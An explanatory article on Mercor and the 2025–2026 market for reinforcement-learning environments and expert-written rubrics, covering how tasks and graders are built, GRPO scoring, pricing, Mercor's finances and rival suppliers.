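# Mercor and the 2025 boom in reinforcement-learning environments and expert-written rubrics

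## What AI laboratories began to buy in 2025

In 2025 the leading AI laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, shifted spending towards reinforcement-learning (RL) environments and rubrics. Until then they had mostly paid people to write example answers and to pick the better of two chatbot replies. An RL environment is a simulated workplace, with files, applications and tools, in which an AI model attempts tasks and gets a score for each attempt. In reinforcement learning, the model tries the same task many times, and training shifts it towards the attempts that scored well. Rubrics are the marking schemes that lawyers, bankers and other professionals write for grading the work.

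Mercor, a San Francisco marketplace for expert contractors, is one of the best-known sellers. Three college students founded it in 2023 to match programmers in India with American employers. Quinn's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, a profile on the website of the Mercor investor Felicis, dates the company's turn towards supplying AI laboratories to an August 2023 meeting with the founding team of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025, BNN Bloomberg's *AI startup led by 21-year-old Thiel fellow lands US$2 billion valuation* still grouped Mercor with hiring companies such as HireVue and ZipRecruiter. By November 2026, investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, and its co-founder and chief executive, Brendan Foody, said its network had more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

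### Written answers and preference labels

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, is an example of a model trained on the older products. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work of a team of 40 contractors. They wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. They also ranked several of the model's own outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, which is called preference labelling. OpenAI trained a separate reward model on the rankings to predict which output a person would prefer, then used RL to push the main model towards outputs with high predicted scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

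Most of the prompts asked only for text. Nearly half asked the model to generate something, such as a short story, and many of the rest were open questions, brainstorming or chat. A contractor can read two answers to such a prompt and say which is better. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), preference training mainly changes the style of a model's answers (their tone, format and warmth), with a smaller gain in ability.

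Agents are harder to evaluate. An agent is a model that operates software by itself, opening files, running code and editing documents until it signals that the job is done. In *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a Mercor paper that tests agents on professional work, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 35 steps and about a million tokens (word fragments) per run. Nobody can quickly compare two records of that length and pick the better one, and a well-phrased closing message doesn't show whether the figure in the spreadsheet is right.

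Written demonstrations are also hard to produce, because it is slow and expensive for people to record every step of a long computer task. Lambert still finds the old data useful, because examples teach a model the format for calling a tool and preference labels can improve its judgement about when to call one. But when a task takes many steps, the reward comes only after the whole run, and Lambert regards success or failure in the environment as the natural thing to train on.

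### Training against a grader

The alternative is RL with checkable rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an openly documented family of language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. Training then runs in a loop.

1. The training software gives the model a prompt, say a mathematics problem or a bug to fix.
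2. The model makes many separate attempts, which practitioners call rollouts or trajectories.
3. A grader scores each attempt. It can be a unit test (a short program that checks whether code behaves correctly), a comparison with a known answer, or a second language model applying a rubric.
4. The software adjusts the model's internal weights so that the high-scoring attempts become more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Then it moves to the next prompt.

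People write the prompt and the grader, and the model learns from its own attempts, so nobody has to write out a solution for it to copy.

Graders are harder to build for some subjects than for others. Foody (2025), in *Welcome to The Era of Evals*, describes a range of tasks from games, mathematics and code, where a program can check whether the result is correct, to legal briefs, investment memos and therapy, where experts hold several defensible opinions. Foody proposes rewards based on rubrics for the latter group.

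The laboratories' purchases moved along roughly the same range. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment companies and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI. They report that mathematics and coding came first and that office work, such as updating customer records in Salesforce or building a pivot table, was growing fast. Foody describes a stage in between, when the laboratories were building "deep research" agents, which search the web and write reports. Those agents needed only a search tool, so experts could write rubrics without filling any applications with data. He says the applications came in 2025, once the laboratories saw that their models were weakest at using everyday software and the context stored in it.

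### Worlds, applications and tasks

Foody gave that history in a 2026 talk to companies interested in training their own models, available as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. He divides an environment into three parts:

- Worlds are the contents of a project or company: all the messages, slides, documents and spreadsheets that would exist if it were real.
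- Apps are close copies of commercial software, such as Salesforce or Microsoft 365, which the agent operates through typed commands, a programming interface or the screen.
- Tasks are prompts with verifiers, his word for graders.

In July 2026 Mercor announced the purchase of Deeptune, which had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications. The purchase gave Mercor a supply of these copies to use as reinforcement-learning environments.

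Barber and Denain define these terms a little differently. An environment, in their usage, is the set of actions open to the model plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as a file system or the state of a simulated website. A task is separate from the environment and consists of a prompt and a grader. In one of their examples, the environment is a copy of Airbnb, the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates, and the grader checks the listing that the model returns.

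The terms "environment" and "task" are not standardised. In older RL theory, the environment includes the reward function, and a task is just a starting state. In the industry, some people use "environment" for a single software container holding one task, while others mean a whole collection. The difference affects counts and price comparisons, because a copy of Excel may support hundreds of tasks, while a code repository often supports only one. Barber and Denain's division is easier to work with. They treat the environment as the workplace and the task as one assignment in it, together with its grader.

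The same task and grader can also serve as an eval, a test of what a model can do. An employee at an environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training material outnumbered requests for evals by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

### A legal environment, step by step

In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody describes an environment for corporate lawyers. Lawyers from large firms such as Latham & Watkins write a scenario based on a project they worked on, then outline a data room, the shared store of documents for a deal or dispute. The outline lists the messages, emails and files, including file sizes. AI models draft much of the content under the lawyers' direction. Mercor then loads the data room into clones of Google Workspace, so that the agent finds the material where a junior lawyer would, scattered among mail, folders and documents.

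In the sample task, the agent must work out and compare the maximum total liability of Sterling Oil Tankers International Limited and Cooper Jefferies Energy Corporation under the Oil and Petroleum Act. The facts it needs are somewhere in the data room. A rubric lists what an accurate answer must contain, and the lawyers try to word it so that an agent cannot earn the points without doing the work.

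The environment comes from APEX, the AI Productivity Index, which is Mercor's family of benchmarks, and the APEX-Agents paper fills in how such a world gets made. A team of professionals takes roles, such as partner and associate, and spends five to ten days delivering the project from scratch while one of them plays the client. The 12 law worlds hold 161 files each on average. Every world has nine applications, among them mail, chat, a calendar and spreadsheets, and Mercor switches web search off so that results stay reproducible. The experts then wrote 160 law tasks, with an average of 4.57 criteria each, and estimated that a lawyer would need about 2.4 hours per task. (Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, the September 2026 revision, keeps the 12 law worlds and halves the number of law tasks.)

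Each criterion is a short statement that is either true or false of the agent's output. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, judges the criteria one at a time. It receives the prompt, the output, a log of what the agent changed and the criterion, but no record of the steps the agent took. Vidgen and colleagues found that its verdicts matched those of human experts on 98.5% of 747 judgements. When professionals who had not written or reviewed the tasks worked through 96 of them from scratch, a tenth had a minor fault in the prompt, the rubric or the labelling.

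### From scores to an update

A score by itself does not tell the training software how far to move the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a simple and widely used answer, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

adjusted score = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

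In an invented example, a lawyer writes a rubric for a liability question with three criteria: 5 points for the correct liability figures, 3 for the provision that sets them, and 2 for stating the difference between the companies. The model makes four attempts, with an average score of 0.5 and a population standard deviation of about 0.21.

| Attempt | Criteria met | Score | Score minus average | Adjusted score |
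|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2-point only | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.41 |
| B | 5-point only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3-point and 2-point | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5-point and 3-point | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.41 |

Training reinforces attempt D, discourages attempt A, and does neither to B or C. The lawyer's weights gave B and C the same score, although only B found the right figures. The adjusted score applies to every token of an attempt, so training encourages any pointless detour in D as much as its good steps.

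The adjusted scores depend only on how attempts in the group compare with one another. Scores of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 would produce the same adjusted scores as those in the table, so a small grading error among similar attempts can push the model strongly in the wrong direction. This is one reason buyers care so much about whether a rubric ranks attempts as an expert would.

The example also shows the value of partial credit. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula for a pass/fail grader, which scores a correct answer 1 and anything else 0. If a pass required all ten points, the four attempts above would all score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. Vidgen and colleagues note more generally that the share of criteria met can be more informative for training than a pass or fail, because it rewards partial progress.

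### Why difficulty matters

When all the attempts in a group score the same, each one equals the average and every adjusted score is zero, so a task the model always solves is as useless for training as one it never solves. Developers track this with pass@1, the chance that a model solves a task in a single attempt, and pass@16, the chance that it succeeds at least once in sixteen. Foody's rule of thumb is that the model should fail a good training task on a single try but solve it once or twice in sixteen.

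Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed would accept harder tasks, with a pass rate as low as 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Such tasks need large groups of attempts to make a success likely. If a model has a 3% chance on each independent attempt, it has only about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts. That chance rises to about 86% with 64 attempts and about 98% with 128. More attempts require more computing, so a laboratory must pay for the runs needed to learn from a hard task as well as for the expert who writes it.

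The formula gives a rare success a lot of weight. With one pass and fifteen failures under a pass/fail grader, the pass gets an adjusted score of about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26.

A model's chance of passing varies widely across real tasks, rather than staying at a flat 3%. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 passed 23% of attempts on APEX-Agents. If its chance had been 23% on every task, it would have solved about 88% of them at least once in eight tries. It actually solved 40% at least once and 11% on all eight tries, so 29% of the tasks had a mixture of passes and failures. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2 on the set with eight attempts per task and a pass/fail grader, the model would have learned nothing from the other 71%, because every attempt at a given task would have received the same grade. Partial credit would have made some of those tasks useful, since about a third of GPT-5.2's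 runs met some but not all of the criteria.

Which tasks are useful also changes as a model improves. One person told Barber and Denain that a good collection mixes tasks the model passes 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. The impossible ones become learnable after some training, and a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Leading scores on Mercor's APEX-Agents tasks have risen quickly toward that level. In January 2026 no model met more than 39.5% of the criteria on average. The leading scores have since reached 67.9% in law, 67.3% in consulting and 55.7% in investment banking.

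## Mercor's case that human experts are the bottleneck

Training uses up tasks, and harder ones must replace them. Brendan Foody argues that in most professions only human experts can write these harder tasks. Mercor sells those experts' work, so he gains when laboratories agree with him. His account of what is scarce has also changed, from good matching of people to jobs in early 2025, to evals by that summer, to environments by July 2026.

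### From hiring to evals

In *Announcing Mercor's Series B*, written in February, Foody (2025) called the job market the world's largest and most inefficient market and promised to match billions of people with the right work. He described supplying experts to AI developers as the company's "current focus" and hoped to reach every other sector later. The announcement doesn't mention evals, rubrics or environments. Mercor's original business was simpler still, according to Roytburg (2025) in *Meet the world’s youngest self-made billionaire*. Its first client paid $500 a week for a developer abroad, and Mercor passed on about 70% of it.

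Four months later, in *Welcome to The Era of Evals*, Foody argued from AI research instead:

1. RL now works so well that a model can reach the top of any eval somebody builds.
2. The main obstacle to using agents across the economy is therefore a lack of evals.
3. The laboratories' existing evals are mostly academic and don't reflect what customers want done.
4. Somebody must build evals for everything else, with rubrics for the more subjective work.

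He also argues that an environment or eval turns a company's recurring expense into a one-time cost. Most office work recurs, so companies pay for it repeatedly, but in his view a model trained on the environment or eval can do the work from then on.

The essay also considers the alternative of letting models learn from real results, such as pupils' test scores or closed sales. Foody expects that to happen eventually, but he thinks models will still need rewards for the steps along the way. A sale may close after months of calls and emails, and the result alone doesn't show which of them helped. People can judge the steps, so he concludes that human guidance will always be needed.

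### Teaching a job once

In the October 2025 Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Foody why Mercor was offering poets $150 an hour. Foody replied that a poet teaches the model once and the laboratory then applies the lesson across billions of users.

Foody divided training data into finished work, which a model can imitate, and ways of measuring success, such as rubrics and unit tests. He considers the measures more valuable because RL depends on them. When Cowen asked what data he would choose to improve a model's poetry if he could have any, Foody asked for a rubric that would reward a poem for evoking the right idea and penalise it for particular faults.

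Cowen objected that Immanuel Kant essentially defined taste as what a rubric cannot capture. Foody answered that people with taste could go back to preference labelling and choose between pairs of poems, so he accepts that rubrics may not work for everything.

As he describes it, the expert's job requires no technical knowledge of AI. A lawyer or banker looks for a mistake the model makes and writes a criterion that catches it. Law is a good field for this because practitioners have never written down much of what they know about the right way to handle a matter, so a model can't learn it from the web.

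Foody expects training AI to become ordinary office work. An investment banker who now analyses new company documents every couple of weeks would teach an agent to do it. A customer-support worker would find the agent's errors and turn them into environments. He told Cowen he wouldn't be surprised if most high-end knowledge workers were training models within five years, in their regular jobs or through Mercor. The following month he told Roytburg that AI would automate perhaps two-thirds of knowledge work.

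*Unlocking human potential in the AI economy* (Foody, 2025), which announced Mercor's Series C funding on 27 October, repeated the idea that professionals would teach an agent a job once so that it could do the job a million times. But Mercor still planned to spend the money as a marketplace would, on a larger talent network, better matching and faster delivery.

### Buying the software

Mercor then began buying companies that built environments. By 6 February 2026 it had acquired Sepal AI, which made training data, benchmarks and RL environments, according to *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026), a notice from Orrick, the law firm that advised Mercor. Mercor announced its acquisition of Deeptune five months later.

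Foody's March 2026 essay explained why the laboratories would need so many environments. He compared current models to new graduates, who are talented but fail if a company doesn't introduce them to its systems and standards. The United States has more than 800 occupations, each with dozens of core workflows. A corporate lawyer, for example, reviews confidentiality agreements, marks up supplier contracts and negotiates who pays if something goes wrong, moving between email, a document system and a spreadsheet.

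He argued that coding had a head start because programmers had already published repositories with unit tests. Researchers could turn these into SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real reported bugs, and then work on raising the score. Law, medicine, finance and consulting have no comparable set of ready-made tests. This is one of the more persuasive parts of his case because it explains the early progress in coding without assuming that coding is easier.

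By July, Foody was describing a different bottleneck. In *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*, Foody (2026) wrote that a model could learn almost any task that people can clearly define and score, and that the constraint had "shifted to the environments themselves". Mercor's experts were already writing the tasks and graders. Deeptune, which had Mercor as a customer, had the copies of business software in which to run them. The claim may well be right, but Foody made it while announcing the purchase that it justified.

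Foody also had a personal stake. Lazarus (2026) reported in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that he had put his own money into Deeptune's $43 million funding round as an angel investor, three months before the acquisition. He told her that a possible acquisition "was in a lot of ways the main motivation, actually." Dina (2026) raised the question of a conflict of interest in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. A higher price would reward Foody as a Deeptune shareholder at the expense of Mercor's other owners. But his holding in Mercor is worth billions on paper, probably far more than his Deeptune stake, so he had little reason to overpay. The companies didn't disclose the price, so outsiders can't check whether Mercor overpaid.

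### Work that a model cannot grade

The June 2025 essay did not address whether laboratories short of tasks and rubrics could have their own models write them. Foody responded to this objection in the 2026 Sequoia Capital talk, saying that people are needed, "almost definitionally", to measure what lies beyond a model's ability.

Foody's example was Anthropic's model, Fable. A lab that wants to improve Fable can't rely on it to list its own mistakes, because it might get half the criteria right and half wrong, which Foody considers too noisy for training. A slide deck is hard to grade for a similar reason. There may be ten good ways to build one and dozens of ways to spoil it, and a model that made one of those mistakes may not recognise it afterwards. He compared having a model grade itself to asking someone to mark their own homework.

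He allowed several exceptions:

- In mathematics, a model can learn from whether it reached the right answer.
- In cybersecurity, one agent can attack a system while another defends it, so the contest supplies much of the grading. People are still useful for designing realistic systems to attack.
- Some coding tasks don't need a human author.
- A weaker model can learn from tasks that a stronger one writes, a form of distillation.

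Even outside these areas, models do much of the work. They draft documents for the environments and help the expert see where an attempt went wrong. Foody says that people must decide what counts as a good answer to a hard task, because a model at the limit of its ability gets this wrong. This claim is narrower than the slogan that AI needs human data.

When asked what would come after the current environments, he named much longer tasks and simulated coworkers. He said agents mostly don't train on jobs that would take a person more than ten hours, and that suppliers must start building jobs that would take 100 or even 1,000. He finds that most people say 60% or 70% of their tasks involve other people, but he guessed that about 1% of evals test this. He mentioned tau-bench, which tests how an agent deals with a simulated customer, as a partial exception.

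In October 2025 Foody told Cowen he would be "shocked" if models weren't enormously capable at very long jobs with many tools within six to twelve months. He was describing work of 50 or 100 hours. By the time of the Sequoia talk, laboratories had barely begun training on such tasks, which counts against his forecast but supports his argument that plenty of work remains for the people who build the tasks.

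### Companies as customers

When announcing Mercor's Series D funding in November 2026, Foody wrote that a business outside the laboratories could start from a capable open model, one whose weights anyone can download, and train it further for much less than a laboratory spends at the frontier. The business would need knowledge that no model already has, both of how people do a task and of how that company does it with its own systems, policies and standards. Mercor would build evals from the company's workflows and use the results to decide what further training the model needed.

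A week later Mercor hired Jason Wei from Meta as chief scientist. Wei was first author of the 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which showed that large models solve more multi-step problems when the prompt includes worked examples. At OpenAI he worked on the o1 reasoning model and Deep Research, and helped develop HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against rubrics written by doctors. Foody said Wei had been a Mercor customer for several years, according to *思维链之父Jason Wei离开Meta，加盟200亿美元AI独角兽* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Wei said he joined because data would shape the next stage of AI as more companies trained models.

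Wei joined a research group that Mercor had introduced in October. The group tests models on real work, has experts diagnose the failures, turns the diagnoses into training data, then trains the model and tests it again. Its members include Victor Barres, first author of tau²-bench, the successor to the test that Foody mentioned. This work goes beyond what a marketplace would need to introduce people to employers. Wei had bought this kind of data, so his move suggests he thought it worth working on, though Mercor now pays him too.

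### When a one-time cost runs out

The promise to turn recurring work into a one-time cost attracts buyers, but it is a problem for the seller, because demand for experts should fall once a laboratory has paid them for each kind of work.

In the Sequoia talk, Foody gave the example of a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, or $1,500. If an agent needed 100 such tasks to learn a job, the expert pay would come to $150,000, before Mercor's margin and the cost of computing. If the job cost $1,500 each time a person did it and $50 each time the agent did, the savings would cover the expert pay after 104 repetitions. A small firm might need years to reach that number, while a laboratory with millions of users could reach it in a day. Mercor earns money from the initial $150,000 of expert work but not from the repetitions.

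How long the work lasts depends on how much of the economy is still uncovered by benchmarks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 AI benchmarks with the US government's list of occupations and their tasks. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, leaving 17,873 uncovered. Foody says that some frontier laboratories might buy 50,000 training tasks a month from Mercor. At that rate, a laboratory would take about three years to buy 100 training tasks for each uncovered task, or about thirty years to buy 1,000 for each.

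These limits are rough because the map counts only public agent benchmarks that models haven't yet mastered, and laboratories also have private collections. Many of the gaps also involve physical work, which models can't learn from copies of office software. For example, the benchmarks cover only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

Foody replies that the work keeps expanding. He says that the same job has different requirements at different companies, tasks will get longer, and agents must learn to deal with people. In the March 2026 essay he predicted that "for decades to come" people would still be able to do some tasks that models can't, because expertise involves so many unusual cases. He expects progress to be much slower in physical work than in office work.

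He hasn't addressed how far training on one kind of work carries over to another. At Sequoia he told potential customers that a model trained on Mercor's legal, banking and consulting tasks had also improved on other benchmarks. That is a good reason to buy the data, but it also means experts may not have to teach each of the 800 occupations separately. The better the training carries over, the sooner the one-time work ends. He also hasn't said how often an environment needs replacing when the software or the law changes, which would be the most natural source of repeat business.

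Mercor also applies the one-time-cost argument to its own products. Foody said the company had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in ready-made datasets that it sells to several customers, because it makes little sense for ten laboratories to each build the same thing. This benefits Mercor, which can sell an expert's work many times although the expert does it only once.

Demand has grown so far. Foody put Mercor's payments to experts at over $2 million a day in March 2026. By August the company was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In November The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported plans for an Asian office to seek customers among Chinese model developers. But these figures don't show how long the demand will last, because a one-off construction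 project would also grow rapidly in its early years.

Teaching models is still occasional work for most of the people who do it, far from the main occupation of knowledge workers that the forecast describes. The August payments come to about $133 per contractor per day, less than the poets' hourly rate. The 30,000 contractors were also well under 1% of the five million people in Mercor's network.

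### Staying ahead of the model

The other difficulty is that if people are useful because they can judge work that a model can't, fewer of them count as experts each time the model improves.

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the average accountant.

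The result undercuts Foody's description of the job to Cowen, in which anyone who knows a subject can find the model's mistakes. Claude made no mistakes on these tasks for a junior accountant to find, so Mercor would need more senior people or harder tasks, both of which cost more. The tasks were well defined and of medium length, so the result doesn't show that Claude could replace an accounting department.

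Foody told Cowen that models would soon automate 50% or 75% of what experts do, then struggle for a very long time with the last 25%. Speaking of job interviews, he said a model might beat any single interviewer but still do worse than all the experts in a field together. Experts would then specialise in whatever the model still got wrong. In the Series D post he went further, claiming that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He doesn't estimate how many experts that would employ or say what happens to those whose knowledge the models have absorbed.

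Foody's claim that measuring a model "almost definitionally" takes something more capable is also too strong. A lawyer who designs a data room can grade a model's search for the decisive clause, even if the model searches better than she does, because she knows where she put it. A model that plants a clause has the same advantage, so tasks of this sort may not need a human author. Foody's argument holds better for work such as a slide deck or an investment memo, where the hard part is saying what would make the result good.

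The exception for distillation matters more now that Mercor is seeking corporate customers. A business that starts from an open model will often be training something weaker than the best model available. By Foody's account, the stronger model could then write many of the training tasks. But it couldn't supply the company's private knowledge, such as which discounts a sales manager will approve or how a bank wants its memos laid out. This part of Mercor's case doesn't depend on people being cleverer than models, so it can hold even if AI improves a good deal.

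But the people who have that knowledge already work for the customer. Foody's example in the March essay was Mercor's own support staff, who have stopped answering hundreds of similar requests and now update the documentation and evals for an agent that answers them. For a company whose employees can teach an agent their own jobs, Mercor's software and methods may be worth more than its network of outside experts.

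## The market for environments: investors, rival suppliers and doubters

AI laboratories could hire experts and build environments themselves, but in 2025 they were buying much of this material from outside. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, a venture capital firm's essay from January 2026, put Anthropic's spending much lower, in the tens of millions of dollars a year.

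Both figures may be right. The first was a budget under discussion, while Wing's estimate covers only suppliers that focus on coding and computer use. Wing expected the spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still leave it below $500 million. Either amount is small next to the projection Barber and Denain give for the cost of OpenAI's research computing in 2026, about $19 billion.

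### Who builds environments

The number of sellers grew quickly. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 companies in January. Most had fewer than 20 employees and sold to no more than three customers.

These specialists differ a good deal. Mechanize builds software-engineering tasks, while Deeptune copied business applications before Mercor bought it. Prime Intellect publishes its environments openly and runs a hub where other developers can share theirs. It also sells computing and training tools to companies that want their own agents. Mayfield, a venture capital firm, reported that Prime Intellect had raised $130 million at a $1 billion valuation. Fleet's annualised revenue rose from $1 million late in 2025 to more than $60 million in 2026, according to The Information. Fleet calculates that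 figure by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so it had sold about $15 million of environments in three months.

Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake supplied human-labelled data before they moved into environments. Their advantage is staffing, because if a laboratory suddenly needs a hundred tax accountants, these firms can put them to work faster than the laboratory could hire them. Kourabi and Patel considered Surge the larger and more established company in January, with annualised revenue of about $1 billion.

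The laboratories also have their own teams. Barber and Denain point to job advertisements from xAI and Anthropic, and to Cursor, which makes a coding tool and can turn its users' activity into training tasks. Software companies are also natural partners because they know the quirks of their own products, as Salesforce does, better than anyone who copies them.

### How Scale AI lost its customers

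Scale AI used to be one of the laboratories' largest data suppliers. Kourabi and Patel put its 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, with considerable spending from all the main laboratories. In June 2025 Meta took a large stake in Scale, and some of Scale's leaders joined Meta's superintelligence group. Several other laboratories then mostly stopped buying from Scale.

They left because they competed with Meta and did not want it to learn what they were trying to teach their next models. A laboratory that orders thousands of tasks on tax returns or chip design reveals this to its supplier.

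Kourabi and Patel write that Scale left a large gap for firms such as Surge, Mercor and Handshake to fill. The laboratories changed suppliers and kept buying. Scale's losses are therefore good evidence that a supplier can lose its best customers within months, but they don't show that laboratories want to stop using suppliers.

### What investors expect

In *Transforming the Future of Labor*, Peechu and Detweiler explained why Felicis led Mercor's Series B funding in February 2025. They wrote that the next decade of AI improvements would equal "GPUs + algorithms + expert human data". They argued that AI developers had already used the public web, so the remaining valuable knowledge was in people's heads. When Felicis invested again that October, Peechu wrote in *The Horizon of Expertise* that data quality separates useful AI from "just another slop machine". Felicis gains if others come to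 agree, because its Mercor shares would be worth more.

Andreessen Horowitz led a funding round for Deeptune on a different theory. *Investing in Deeptune* (Mascorro and Casado, 2026) argued that environments turn data "from a labor problem into an engineering and research problem", and increasingly into a computing problem. Mascorro and Casado were also promoting a company their firm was investing in.

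Both investors are enthusiastic, but their theories conflict. If Felicis is right, the scarce resource is expertise, such as a banker's knowledge of what a good memo looks like, and a network of experts is worth a lot. The network is worth less if, as Andreessen Horowitz's theory implies, good software can produce more training material with less human labour. Buying Deeptune reduced Mercor's exposure to that risk.

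Wing compares environments to the software that lets chip designers check a circuit before they manufacture it. It thinks AI models are already capable enough for much professional work, and that the hard part is reliably checking whether they have done it properly. Wing expects laboratories to pay for the early, unfinished versions of this technology, and ordinary companies to follow once suppliers can use it to solve a business problem.

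Wing cites Scale as a precedent. Scale started with a handful of self-driving-car developers as customers and later moved on to AI laboratories, which is encouraging for a supplier with few customers. But what happened to Scale after Meta's investment, which Wing doesn't discuss, makes the precedent look less encouraging.

### What the material costs

Prices vary widely, and most of the public figures come from interviews or from sellers.

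| Purchase | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task from Mercor | $50 to $10,000 | Sequoia Capital |
| Exclusive use of an environment or task | Four to five times the shared price | Barber and Denain |

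Tasks can easily cost more in total than the software in which the agent performs them. For a $20,000 website copy, 200 tasks at $500 each would cost $100,000. The laboratory can reuse the copy for later models, but it has to replace tasks as its models master them. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which would cost only a few million dollars at the usual price.

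Exclusive tasks cost more because a company that sells a task to only one laboratory cannot sell it to the others. The company therefore asks for roughly what four or five shared sales would bring in.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that laboratories should pay more for tasks. At the computing costs of the time, Mechanize considered spending much less than $500 on a task inefficient, and it expected that threshold to rise about fivefold within a year. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's estimate that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. If a laboratory buys a $200 task instead of a $500 one, and the cheaper task is 12.5 percentage points more likely to be useless, the expected extra waste of computing is $300, which cancels the saving. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound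 as long as the more expensive tasks are better.

In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody describes a ten-hour task that requires $1,500 in expert pay. He also mentions customers who offer $2,000 per task for legal environments. If the ten-hour task sold at that price, Mercor would have $500, or 25%, left after paying for the expert work.

At $2,000 each, the 50,000 tasks a month that some laboratories might buy would cost $100 million a month. Mercor's gross revenue from all its customers averaged about $102 million a month in the first half of 2026, so either most tasks sell for much less than $2,000 or orders that large are unusual.

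### What Mercor keeps

Mercor's gross revenue is everything its customers pay, including the money it passes on to experts. The Information, which saw the company's financial documents, reported gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, up 70% from all of 2025. That implies about $361 million for 2025, so average monthly gross revenue was about 3.4 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in 2025. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report, presents the 70% as year-on-year growth, which makes growth look slower than it was.

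Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and rose to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) also gives the 33% figure. Mercor's gross profit was roughly $97 million in 2025 and about $200 million in the first half of 2026.

Mercor still has to pay salaries and other costs out of its gross margin. Foody says the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. Peechu described Mercor as profitable in October 2025, but the gross margin alone doesn't show whether it still is.

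Innodata (2026), a listed data supplier, reported an adjusted gross margin of 49% for the same quarter, on revenue of $92.1 million. The companies may count costs differently, but a gap of 16 percentage points suggests that Mercor's margin is low for the industry. Mercor has told investors to expect 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, according to 茄子.

In Foody's example, a 56% margin would require a price of about $3,400 for the ten-hour task. If the price stayed at $2,000, Mercor would have to cut the expert's time to just under six hours or sell the same task to more than one customer. Mercor already does some of both, so the forecast isn't absurd, but it does require a large change in a short time.

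Investors have valued Mercor on its growth. The company was worth $2 billion in February 2025 and $10 billion that October, when it raised $350 million. In November 2026 it announced another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Some of the latest money went to employees selling their shares, and Riley (2026) notes in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that Mercor hasn't said how much. The company also didn't name a lead investor, but the round included Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom.

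Foody said Mercor's gross revenue run rate passed $2 billion in June. The run rate projects current sales over a full year, so it can be much higher than the $614 million that customers spent in six months. The $20 billion valuation is ten times that run rate and about thirty times what Mercor would keep from a year of such sales at a 33% margin.

### Will laboratories keep buying from outside?

The laboratories are already doing more of the work themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain of "substantially more in-housing" as laboratories built up their data teams. Working in-house lets them avoid paying the supplier's margin and keep their training priorities secret. In some fields, such as AI research, they also employ the best experts.

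Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building a human data team to reduce its reliance on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, and they expect the team to get OpenAI more data for the same money. xAI has hired its own tutors since it launched. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it doesn't need anyone to build copies of them, although Kourabi and Patel think internal politics may delay its use of what it knows about their users.

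Dissatisfaction with suppliers gives laboratories another reason. The introduction to *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* (Wright, 2026), a guest post by an RL researcher on Google's Gemini, mentions suppliers that have no domain experts and don't read the records of a model's attempts.

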